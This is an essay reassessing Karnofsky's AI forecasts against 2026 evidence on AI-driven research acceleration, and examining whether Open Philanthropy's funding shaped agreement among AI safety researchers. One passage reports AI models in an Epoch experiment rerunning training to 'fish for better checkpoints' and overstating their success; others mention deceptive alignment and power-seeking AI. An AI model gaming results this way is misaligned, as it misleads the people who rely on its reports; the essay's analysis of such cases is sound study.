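PASTA would do essentially all the human work behind new science and technology, and AI can now do parts of that work extremely well. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every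 step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

Karnofsky's warning against predicting dates from impressive results applies less here than it did to chess, because proving theorems is part of what scientists do. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and software can check whether each attempt has worked.

Programming has the same advantage. Researchers at AI companies increasingly have AI write both their code and the tests for it, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The newsletter also cites measurements by METR, the group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. By early 2026 it was about 12 hours, or about 1,440 times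 the 2022 figure.

In the more expensive scenarios of Cotra's biological anchors forecast, an AI could learn long tasks only through training attempts that each lasted days or more. Nobody has spent close to what that would cost, yet AI now completes some tasks that would take a person longer than a working day. The cheaper versions of Cotra's model therefore look closer to the truth, and the 2021 forecast looks too cautious, at least for work that a computer can check.

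There is less to report from the rest of science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift from using AI to speed up single steps of research to trying to replace whole workflows. It also warns that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Karnofsky's argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps produce more and better AI. The leading AI companies give conflicting accounts of whether this loop has begun.

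Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at the company, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's account of the findings, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google has set formal thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that Google lists both as not reached, and puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 per cent.

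Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more help to maintain its pace. Davidson explained twentieth-century growth similarly, with more researchers making up for scarcer ideas. Both statements could also be slanted. An executive promoting new products has a reason to exaggerate self-improvement, and a company describing its own safety has a reason to report that it hasn't crossed a danger line.

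The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's months-long investigation at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra speed, AI alone made progress a little over 1.5 times as fast.

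Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. The Worldview Investigations team had wanted readers to be able to follow its reasoning on AI without having to trust Open Philanthropy. Five years later, companies hold some of the best evidence on the subject and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

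Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the public findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky works on. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

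Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That could happen if the pace of research doubled over the past year and each new doubling took half as long as the one before, the same pattern that led Roodman's model to project an infinite economy. But one doubling, measured with a wide margin of error, isn't enough evidence that the next will come sooner.

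### How complete automation has to be

In one of his Cold Takes appendices, Karnofsky admits that he could have said more about how complete automation must be before the consequences he describes would follow. He largely avoids the question by defining PASTA to cover essentially all the work of advancing science and technology. The question now matters in practice because AI systems take over some tasks years before others.

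Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding, running experiments and writing up, and ten on choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI does the first part instantly, the project takes ten days and the researchers work ten times faster. Improving AI at those tasks can't speed them up further. To work a hundred times faster, they would also have to hand over nine of the remaining ten days of work to AI.

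In general, if AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI does it ten times faster | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

A lab could therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still see only a modest gain, if coding was never most of its work. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic would fit a lab where half the work still moves at human speed. Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy.

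Several tests suggest which tasks are still hard to hand over to AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a new way to train language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on specialised AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method people had recently invented, which the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

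GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown lowers the figure to 15 per cent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they recognised in their own records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye aren't sure whether to call this cheating or confusion. Either way, a person would have to check everything the models reported, which would use up some of the time the models save.

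It is also a small example of the problem Karnofsky saw in training that rewards only results, though it doesn't support his further claim that a system trained this way might one day take power from humans.

The human paper was probably in two newer models' training data, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the known method. Fable 5.1 started to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing an idea was still difficult even when the AI didn't have to come up with it. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

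*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a different experiment, which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had written the two papers graded the results and rejected both.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. AI kept improving quickly on tasks a computer could check, but it did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

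Companies now train AI largely by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding success. This works well when a computer can recognise success at once, but badly for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Karnofsky predicted this obstacle in his appendix on biological anchors, and of his predictions about what would slow AI down, this one has held up best.

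The calculation above assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, and they may not. If experiments take almost no effort to run, a lab can try a thousand mediocre ideas instead of choosing ten good ones, so it relies less on judgement. The human share may also shrink. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating these ratings every year would show whether the lowest-rated tasks are catching up.

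Epoch has also tested AI on ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, recall that a colleague once tried to hand his work to AI and saw it fail every task. By October 2026, the best models scored an average of 65 per cent on a wider set of real tasks from the organisation, such as graphic design and planning research. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later test gave credit for partly finished work. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two most capable by Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

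Karnofsky was right to call full automation a weak point, and in 2026 the tasks that still need humans limit what AI can do for research. This bottleneck threatens some of his forecasts more than others. A forecast of superintelligence next year requires the last human tasks to disappear almost immediately. But Karnofsky gave transformative AI even odds of arriving by 2060, and a bottleneck of ten or even twenty years would leave plenty of time before then.

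### How the forecasts have moved

Most forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the date by which transformative AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving from about 2050 to about 2040. Cotra also gave it a 35 per cent chance by 2036, more than three times the minimum Karnofsky had stated a year earlier.

The change in Karnofsky's own view is harder to measure. His 2021 figure for 2036 was a minimum and his 2023 figure for the decade (no more than 50 per cent) was a maximum, so he could have held both views at once. His decision to stop running the funder is better evidence that he had become more worried.

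AI researchers as a group also moved their forecasts earlier. The 2017 survey Karnofsky used gave a middle date of about 2061 for machines that outdo people at every task. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 researchers put this at 2047. Because the wording of the questions swayed the earlier answers so much, the direction of the change is probably more reliable than the new date.

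Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has changed his forecast less than most. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is a lower bar than PASTA, since most people can't do original research. The new figure is only a small increase on his 2011 forecast, which named 2028 as the date for even odds and looked eccentric for most of the years since.

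Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, has made one of the most detailed cases for later dates. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, Cotra's middle estimate of the time until AI could do 99 per cent of remote jobs was 13 years, while Erdil's was 40. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that AI has done best at abstract reasoning, which evolution had little time to perfect in humans, and still lacks abilities that come easily to us, such as carrying out long plans in a messy world. He also argues that past breakthroughs each followed a huge increase in computing power. He doubts that automated researchers could make do without further increases, because they would still have to run experiments.

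80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months, more than tripling each year. Nobody can sustain that growth for long without spending a large part of the world's income on it. If computing explains most of the recent progress, Erdil is right to expect a slowdown when the money runs short, but progress could continue on existing chips if automated research is the main cause.

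The evidence from 2026 is split between these views. Google's October report and the failed attempts at original research favour Erdil. METR's investigation favours Cotra, since it found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic, though the company removed some details, including those that might persuade a sceptic. Programming and mathematics have also progressed fast enough to make forty years look long, even to somebody who accepts Erdil's reasoning about what is still missing.

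### Growth, galaxies and lock-in

The world economy shows no sign of explosive growth. According to the International Monetary Fund, it grew by between 3 and 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, no faster than in the decade before the pandemic and about a tenth of the rate Davidson called explosive. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. Tests often cover only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems to pass them.

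Today's ordinary growth figures are not evidence for or against Karnofsky. He expected the explosion to follow PASTA, and the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti forecast would also produce ordinary figures now. Their forecast would be hard to reconcile with several years of 6 or 7 per cent growth in a rich country that used AI widely, and Karnofsky's would be equally hard to reconcile with growth still at 2 per cent long after AI had taken over nearly all research.

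Digital people are as hypothetical as they were in 2021. AI has advanced without anyone copying a human mind, which fits Karnofsky's view that PASTA wouldn't need to resemble one. But the lack of digital people leaves a gap in the later steps of his argument, where he relies on them to explain how a great deal of history could happen before 2100.

Nothing that has happened since 2021 is evidence of whether anyone will fill the galaxy. A proof about prime numbers, for example, doesn't make it any easier to build a settlement that lasts for a billion years. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that human-level AI would let us start colonising the galaxy in 2030 (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). His claim is bolder than anything in Karnofsky's series, but it is a prediction and adds no evidence.

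Lock-in is even further from being tested, because it would begin only after AI had changed who holds power, and confirming that nothing could undo it would take centuries. Recent progress can change Karnofsky's odds only by changing the chance that transformative AI arrives at all. If a reader now puts that chance at 90 per cent by 2100 instead of two-thirds, and keeps Karnofsky's other numbers, the chance that this is the most important century for humanity rises from 33 to 45 per cent, and the chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy rises from 17 to about 23 per cent. The second result still depends on the one-in-four chance he gave in 2021 to a stable galactic civilisation shaped by this century, and no evidence since then gives a reason to raise or lower that estimate.

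## Whether grantees were persuaded, selected or pressed to agree

Nobody can check most of Karnofsky's forecasts for years, so people new to AI safety often ask who else finds them convincing. Many of the people they ask have received money from Open Philanthropy. Their agreement could still be good evidence, depending on how they came to agree.

Suppose ten researchers study the case for transformative AI independently, and each is twice as likely to accept a sound case as an unsound one. If all ten accept it, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them instead adopted the tenth's opinion, the odds only double. If a funder picked all ten because they already agreed, their agreement doesn't change the odds.

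### Five ways to end up agreeing

Persuasion is the simplest explanation. A researcher reads the series, checks the steps and changes their mind.

Selection can produce agreement between a funder and its grantees without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 share the funder's view. The funder supports 30 per cent of those 200 but only 5 per cent of the other 800, perhaps because their plans seem less relevant. It then has 60 grantees who agree with it and 40 who don't, although four-fifths of the field disagrees. The result is similar if the funder is impartial but sceptics rarely apply.

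Deference means adopting a view because of who holds it. This is often sensible, since few people have time to check Cotra's model themselves, but it lets a conclusion spread to many people who don't know the reasons for it. Pressure comes from the fear of losing money or standing. A grantee with this fear may hide their doubts, or gradually stop having them because they are inconvenient.

The funder and its grantees may also agree because they saw the same evidence. Anyone who watched language models improve could have shortened their timelines without hearing from Karnofsky.

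| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Readers who don't want a grant change their minds too |
| Selection | Grantees held the view before their first grant |
| Deference | People repeat a conclusion they can't defend, and revise it when the person they trust does |
| Pressure | People voice doubts in private but not in public, and open critics lose funding |
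| Common evidence | People with no link to the funder change their views in the same direction at about the same time |

Several of these explanations can be true of one person. A student might already be worried about AI, get a grant partly for that reason, and then adopt Cotra's estimated date for the arrival of transformative AI.

### Readers who don't need the money

Machine learning researchers outside effective altruism are useful for testing persuasion, since most of them don't depend on Open Philanthropy. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot study in which about 28 of them, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences, rated introductions to AI risk. These included Cotra's guest post from the series, which tells a story about a child who inherits a fortune, and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI.

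The researchers agreed with these two less than with the others. They found Cotra's post about as informative as several pieces they agreed with more, so they seem to have learned something from it without accepting its conclusion. They commonly complained that the readings were too philosophical or speculative and needed more empirical evidence.

It's hard to separate the arguments from their presentation here, because the researchers knew who had written each piece and preferred technical ones by people in their own profession. They also rated how much they liked and agreed with each piece, not how much it had changed their views. Still, the popularity of both pieces within effective altruism is a poor guide to how well they persuade outsiders.

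Conversation may work better. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, and five or six months later 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People with no grant at stake do sometimes take these arguments seriously, though a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean they agreed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12 per cent. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), months of structured discussion did little to bring the groups closer to agreement, even though they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than values.

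Neither side could persuade the other. If arguments change informed people's views this little, Open Philanthropy and its grantees probably don't agree mainly because one side persuaded the other. More likely, many of them already held similar views when they met.

### What people believed beforehand

An informal survey that Karnofsky cited in the series gives some idea of opinion in the field before he had finished publishing it. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the 44 responses with about 15 earlier estimates and ranked them around fourth highest, above Cotra's. Respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name) were much more worried than the rest. Answers ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95, which suggests that the respondents were not all copying the funder, since their answers would then have been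 close to those of its staff.

The people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 about what drew them to such work had also found the subject without the series. But the funder began making AI grants in 2015, so some of these people may have formed their views while it was already paying them. A proper test of selection would record applicants' beliefs before their first grant, then follow both those who get money and those who don't.

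Open Philanthropy's staff may also have been a selected group. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on its AI governance grants, has written that since 2010 he has personally read the arguments as implying that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. The funder made its first grants on AI risk in 2015. He adds that his overall view, which gives some weight to other people's opinions, is more agnostic.

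This kind of selection isn't improper. People who receive grants for malaria nets presumably think the nets work, and a funder that thinks AI is dangerous will naturally hire and support people who want to make it safer. The selection is a problem only when someone treats those people's agreement as independent evidence that AI is dangerous.

Shared evidence probably explains much of the change in timelines since 2021. Between the 2017 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers moved their forecasts earlier by more than Cotra did. Most of those researchers can't have depended on Open Philanthropy for funding, so progress in AI is a more likely cause of the shift than grants. Karnofsky's dates were also close to the researchers' in 2021, so there was little disagreement about timelines for funding to explain. The pilot study suggests that the funder's staff and outside researchers disagreed more about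 how dangerous AI would be than about timelines.

### Spencer Becker-Kahn in Oxford

Becker-Kahn first read the series as a new member of a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that had received money from Open Philanthropy. The programme had permission to discuss Karnofsky's drafts at one of its introductory meetings. Becker-Kahn recalls being incredulous that very clever people with traditional degrees seemed to be "totally buying into" an unusual worldview that Karnofsky had argued for only loosely.

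He doesn't think deference to Karnofsky's expertise or track record fully explains it. He also points to a "susceptibility towards big, exciting, and unlikely claims" that comes from the community's culture. People feel clever and important when they belong to a group that believes it spots urgent truths before everyone else, and the unlikeliness of the claims is part of the appeal. This would be social rather than financial pressure, since someone who doubts the claims risks feeling less like a member.

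His testimony is valuable because few people have described how a group of new researchers first reacted to the argument. But it is one person's memory of a meeting about two years earlier. The other scholars had chosen to join an institute known for studying humanity's long-term future, so some may have accepted much of the argument before they saw the drafts. A show of hands before and after the reading would have helped establish whether the drafts changed anyone's mind.

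Becker-Kahn discloses that Open Philanthropy, the institute and two other organisations each supported him at some point while he was preparing his critical essay. So a person could take the funder's money and still publish a harsh attack on the man who ran it. This counts against a simple story of pressure, though it doesn't show how many others kept quiet. One reader was surprised that nobody had closely examined such a widely recommended text sooner. By then it had been public for more than a year.

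### Power or judgement

In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. They named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Karnofsky was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report as an Open Philanthropy cluster, because their views rest on similar assumptions.

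The respondents chose to take part, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. Even so, this is the clearest evidence of deference to the funder's staff. Anyone who relied on both Cotra and Karnofsky also counted much of the same evidence twice, because Karnofsky had based his dates largely on Cotra's model.

The survey doesn't show whether people deferred to Cotra's judgement or to the funder's power. In March 2025, someone who had worked for charities inside and outside effective altruism started a debate about this with a forum post. They thought that charities in the movement gave funders' opinions unusual weight. One organisation had changed its strategy after about three sentences of feedback. Leaders at two others had said, roughly, that they didn't fully understand an argument but had come much closer to accepting it because a funder believed it.

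The author warned that the post was an unfinished draft, and much of it concerned animal welfare. The cases are anonymous, so nobody can check them. But the two leaders' remarks are clear examples of deference, and the author says both led to important decisions.

One commenter suspected that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more because of its power than out of respect for its judgement. Another distinguished changing your plans to suit a funder from changing your beliefs. An organisation that needs the money may reasonably change its plans. But people don't like to think they are doing something only for money, so they may come to believe in the plan as well. The same commenter argued that because the funder's opinions already determine so much of what gets done, anyone who also adopts them as beliefs may be counting them twice.

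The head of a charity that gets most of its funding from outside the movement found the examples bizarre. After seven years in charge, this person could hardly think of a situation in which they would defer to a funder. That contrast favours the view that grantees defer because funders have power over them, since a charity that can survive losing a donor can also ignore that donor's advice. It doesn't rule out the view that grantees defer out of respect, because donors outside the movement may also know less about the work.

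### Oliver Habryka's charges

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, made the most serious accusations of pressure in a 2024 comment. He listed many people who had shaped the field, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson, and said none of them could now get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. In his account, the funder wanted people who wouldn't say anything controversial, and it would never tell them so but would give less and less money to those who missed the hint. He also said it avoided policy work even slightly right of centre.

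Habryka warned that he was partly speculating, and he counted his own organisation among those that had lost access to the money. His list was also too broad, since it included Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy.

Another critic, more comfortable than Habryka with political compromise, described an "intellectual monoculture" in which people felt they had to check before saying or doing anything new. This critic accused Open Philanthropy of blocking some efforts to tell policymakers plainly about the dangers of AI, but also credited it with building the field and launching important careers.

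Most of the people Habryka named already believed AI was dangerous, and some were more worried than Karnofsky. If his account is right, the funder was discouraging them from being controversial, not pressing doubters to accept the series. He also says that nearly everyone on his list had received the funder's money, directly or indirectly, in 2022. Another commenter wondered whether the change followed Karnofsky's departure. The charges are therefore weak evidence about why people agreed with the series in its first year or two, though they suggest why someone might keep quiet later.

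Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy turns down most opportunities, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he hears about those reasons are wrong. He said the organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He has also written that the organisation has no single institutional view.

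On politics, he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but said this was far narrower than Habryka's charge. His team looked for other donors for such work, which he said lacked promising projects rather than money. He hoped the field would eventually have several funders as large as Good Ventures.

Muehlhauser also posted examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. Habryka pointed out that some of the examples were writers at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser accepted the correction. The mistake was small, but it shows why it is useful for outsiders to check such lists. A list of the hundreds of grantees who disagreed would be much stronger evidence than the number alone.

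Another employee said that people often ask the team what it thinks of a plan, and that staff tell them if it seems counterproductive. Staff probably mean this as helpful advice, but they can put pressure on people without intending to. Someone who depends on one funder may treat a mild doubt as an instruction, as the organisation that changed course after three sentences apparently did.

Pressure on grantees to agree is hard to test for because the public databases list grants but not refusals. Open Philanthropy could let an outside researcher compare renewal rates for grantees who had publicly disagreed with it and similar grantees who hadn't. Until somebody does this, a critic who loses a grant can't know whether the criticism was the reason, and other grantees will have to guess.

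### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy made its most direct attempt to attract disagreement in 2023, with a contest offering $225,000 in prizes. It had announced the plan in November 2022, saying it wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI (Open Philanthropy, 2022). It took the idea from a competition run by the Future Fund, which had collapsed along with FTX that month.

Entrants wrote about either the probability that somebody develops artificial general intelligence by 1 January 2043 or the probability that, if it arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe. In its contest rules, Open Philanthropy defined such AI roughly as a system that could quickly learn almost any valuable task and do it at or below the cost of human labor, but it also welcomed essays about related ideas, including PASTA.

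All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy, some of them on global health. Their odds for AI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent, and their odds of catastrophe from about 5 to 50 per cent. This supports the claim that there was no house view, at least on the odds. Karnofsky gave over 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, his odds for 2043 are roughly 22 per cent, well inside the judges' range. But the rules described the published work of Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson as broadly representative of the panel's views, so the judges could have shared much of the same outlook while disagreeing widely about the odds.

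Judges in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest based two-thirds of an essay's score on how far it uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. They received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners.

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
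|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of deceptive alignment by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Starting odds for an AI catastrophe, based on comparable cases |
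| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step changes estimates of AI risk |

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow challenged short timelines most directly. If people expected AI to make them rich or kill them soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Inflation-adjusted long-term rates were too low to suggest that investors expected either. This is evidence of what investors believed, but they could have been wrong, and many had probably never considered the question. Halperin later wrote a paper on explosive growth with Davidson, so arguing against the funder's timelines evidently didn't exclude him from later work on the subject.

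Wheaton disputed a fear central to Cotra's guest post, that an AI may behave well in training and then pursue its own ends later. Pope criticized views closer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's than to Open Philanthropy's, so the judges may have found that essay easier to accept.

Bates addressed a method like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of happening, the average risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. But the four equally likely combinations give risks of 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent, so in three out of four cases the true risk is no higher than 9 per cent. Someone can therefore accept a worrying average and still think we probably live in a fairly safe world.

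Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Schukraft calls the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. This rewarded people who had produced unwelcome results with far more money than any of the essay prizes did.

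A staff member said on the forum that the winning entries, taken together, hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". They weren't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, since the contest had been looking for the best challenges. That is a sensible way to choose winners, but changing beliefs was supposed to count for two-thirds of the score. The winners were therefore presumably the most persuasive entries, even though they didn't change the judges' views much.

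The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel of judges. A critic in the same discussion explained that foundations normally fill most of a prize panel with outside experts, allow at least six months for original research, and don't discourage long entries. Open Philanthropy had allowed less than three months after the formal launch and had warned that it would find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with. (It did accept work published since the previous September.)

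The organiser shared the worry about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but thought they would find it harder to say what would change Open Philanthropy's mind. Others agreed that only the funder could know which arguments it found informative. The critic answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are, and that if its staff all had the same blind spot, they would mark down an essay that pointed it out.

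The contest is good evidence that staff could recognise able opponents and were willing to publicise them, but much weaker evidence that people who depend on grants can safely criticise the funder. Entrants were responding to an invitation, and many had no grant to lose. Even a one-off prize of $50,000 is modest next to several years of salary for a research team. The judges published the range of their odds before the contest, and could easily have shown whether the essays changed it by publishing it again afterwards.

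### Research on the field's culture

Academic work on how funding affects belief in AI safety is mostly descriptive. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains its shared values and ways of producing knowledge by examining its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

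They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions is also increasingly shaping how technology companies, academics, journalists and policymakers think about AI. None of this requires giving the student a grant. A funder can affect beliefs by paying for the groups, websites and courses that people encounter long before they apply for money, as Open Philanthropy did with the Rational Animations video. Because applicants then arrive already convinced, the funder can seem to be only selecting people who came to agree on their own.

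Ahmed and colleagues use the FTX Future Fund as their main example of money changing the field. In less than a year, the fund's grants strengthened the community and spread its ideas to outsiders. The community survived the fund's collapse, which suggests its beliefs didn't depend on any one donor's continued support.

They include prize competitions, which complicates the case for Open Philanthropy's contest. A prize can attract criticism, but entrants can also learn from it which questions matter and how to discuss them. A critic who thought "artificial general intelligence" was too confused an idea to have an arrival date could have entered the contest, but would have had to argue this in response to a question about that date.

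The study shows how the community could produce agreement, but doesn't measure how much agreement came about that way. Drawing on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the community's reliance on trust and reputation as a risk, and proposes that researchers share their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also gave up some of academia's strengths. Universities also have fashions and powerful funders, but a young researcher there can usually hope for support from people who don't share one donor's view of AI.

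### What publishing tells an applicant

Karnofsky published the series partly to attract criticism, and to some extent it worked. Because the case was public rather than in private Google Docs, Becker-Kahn could attack it and essayists could win prizes for challenging the beliefs it set out. Publication was also fairer to applicants. People who knew Open Philanthropy's staff could already learn their views in conversation, while strangers had to guess. After 2021, anyone online could read the same case.

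But applicants can also infer from a funder's published beliefs what it would probably like to hear. An applicant who doubts that transformative AI will arrive this century can simply not mention the doubt, or choose a project that matters only if it does arrive. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret in its own essay contest so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to any one judge's beliefs. Grant applicants, however, can often learn who runs the relevant programme and read what that person has written.

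The problem is worse if the funder doesn't say how it will assess an application. In a forum post, the person who built up the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety used no formal criteria for most grants on AI governance. The author had asked all five to correct factual errors, and says none of the corrections changed this point. The author was unhappy with how funders had treated the group, but the complaint suggests a reason for deference, which is that applicants who can't see a funder's criteria will look for hints in its staff's blog posts.

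A funder can publish its reasoning and still reduce applicants' incentive to agree with it. Keeping the reasoning secret would be a poor remedy, because critics couldn't examine it, while well-connected applicants would know as much as before.

### Making it safer to disagree

The author from the Center for AI Policy had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services. Judges gave points for specific results, such as up to eight for providing the promised number of apartments. Independent judges scored what couldn't be measured, the organisers averaged their ratings, and everyone could see the final scores. AI safety has fewer results to count, since nobody can tell which paper prevented a catastrophe, but a funder could still publish its criteria and state that agreeing with its timelines earns no points.

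It could also send applications to reviewers who don't know its staff or expect its money. Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review its research reports. Reviewing grants this way would be slower, and qualified people without ties to the funder may be scarce in such a small field. Economists, security specialists and machine learning researchers could still judge parts of a proposal. They would be most useful for applications that staff had rejected because the premise seemed implausible.

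Critics need longer and more secure funding than a prize can provide. The three-year grants to the Forecasting Research Institute are a better model, though the institute must still think about what happens when they end. A funder could give critics several years of funding upfront and let an outside panel decide on renewal. The funder would then have less power to punish them, even by accident.

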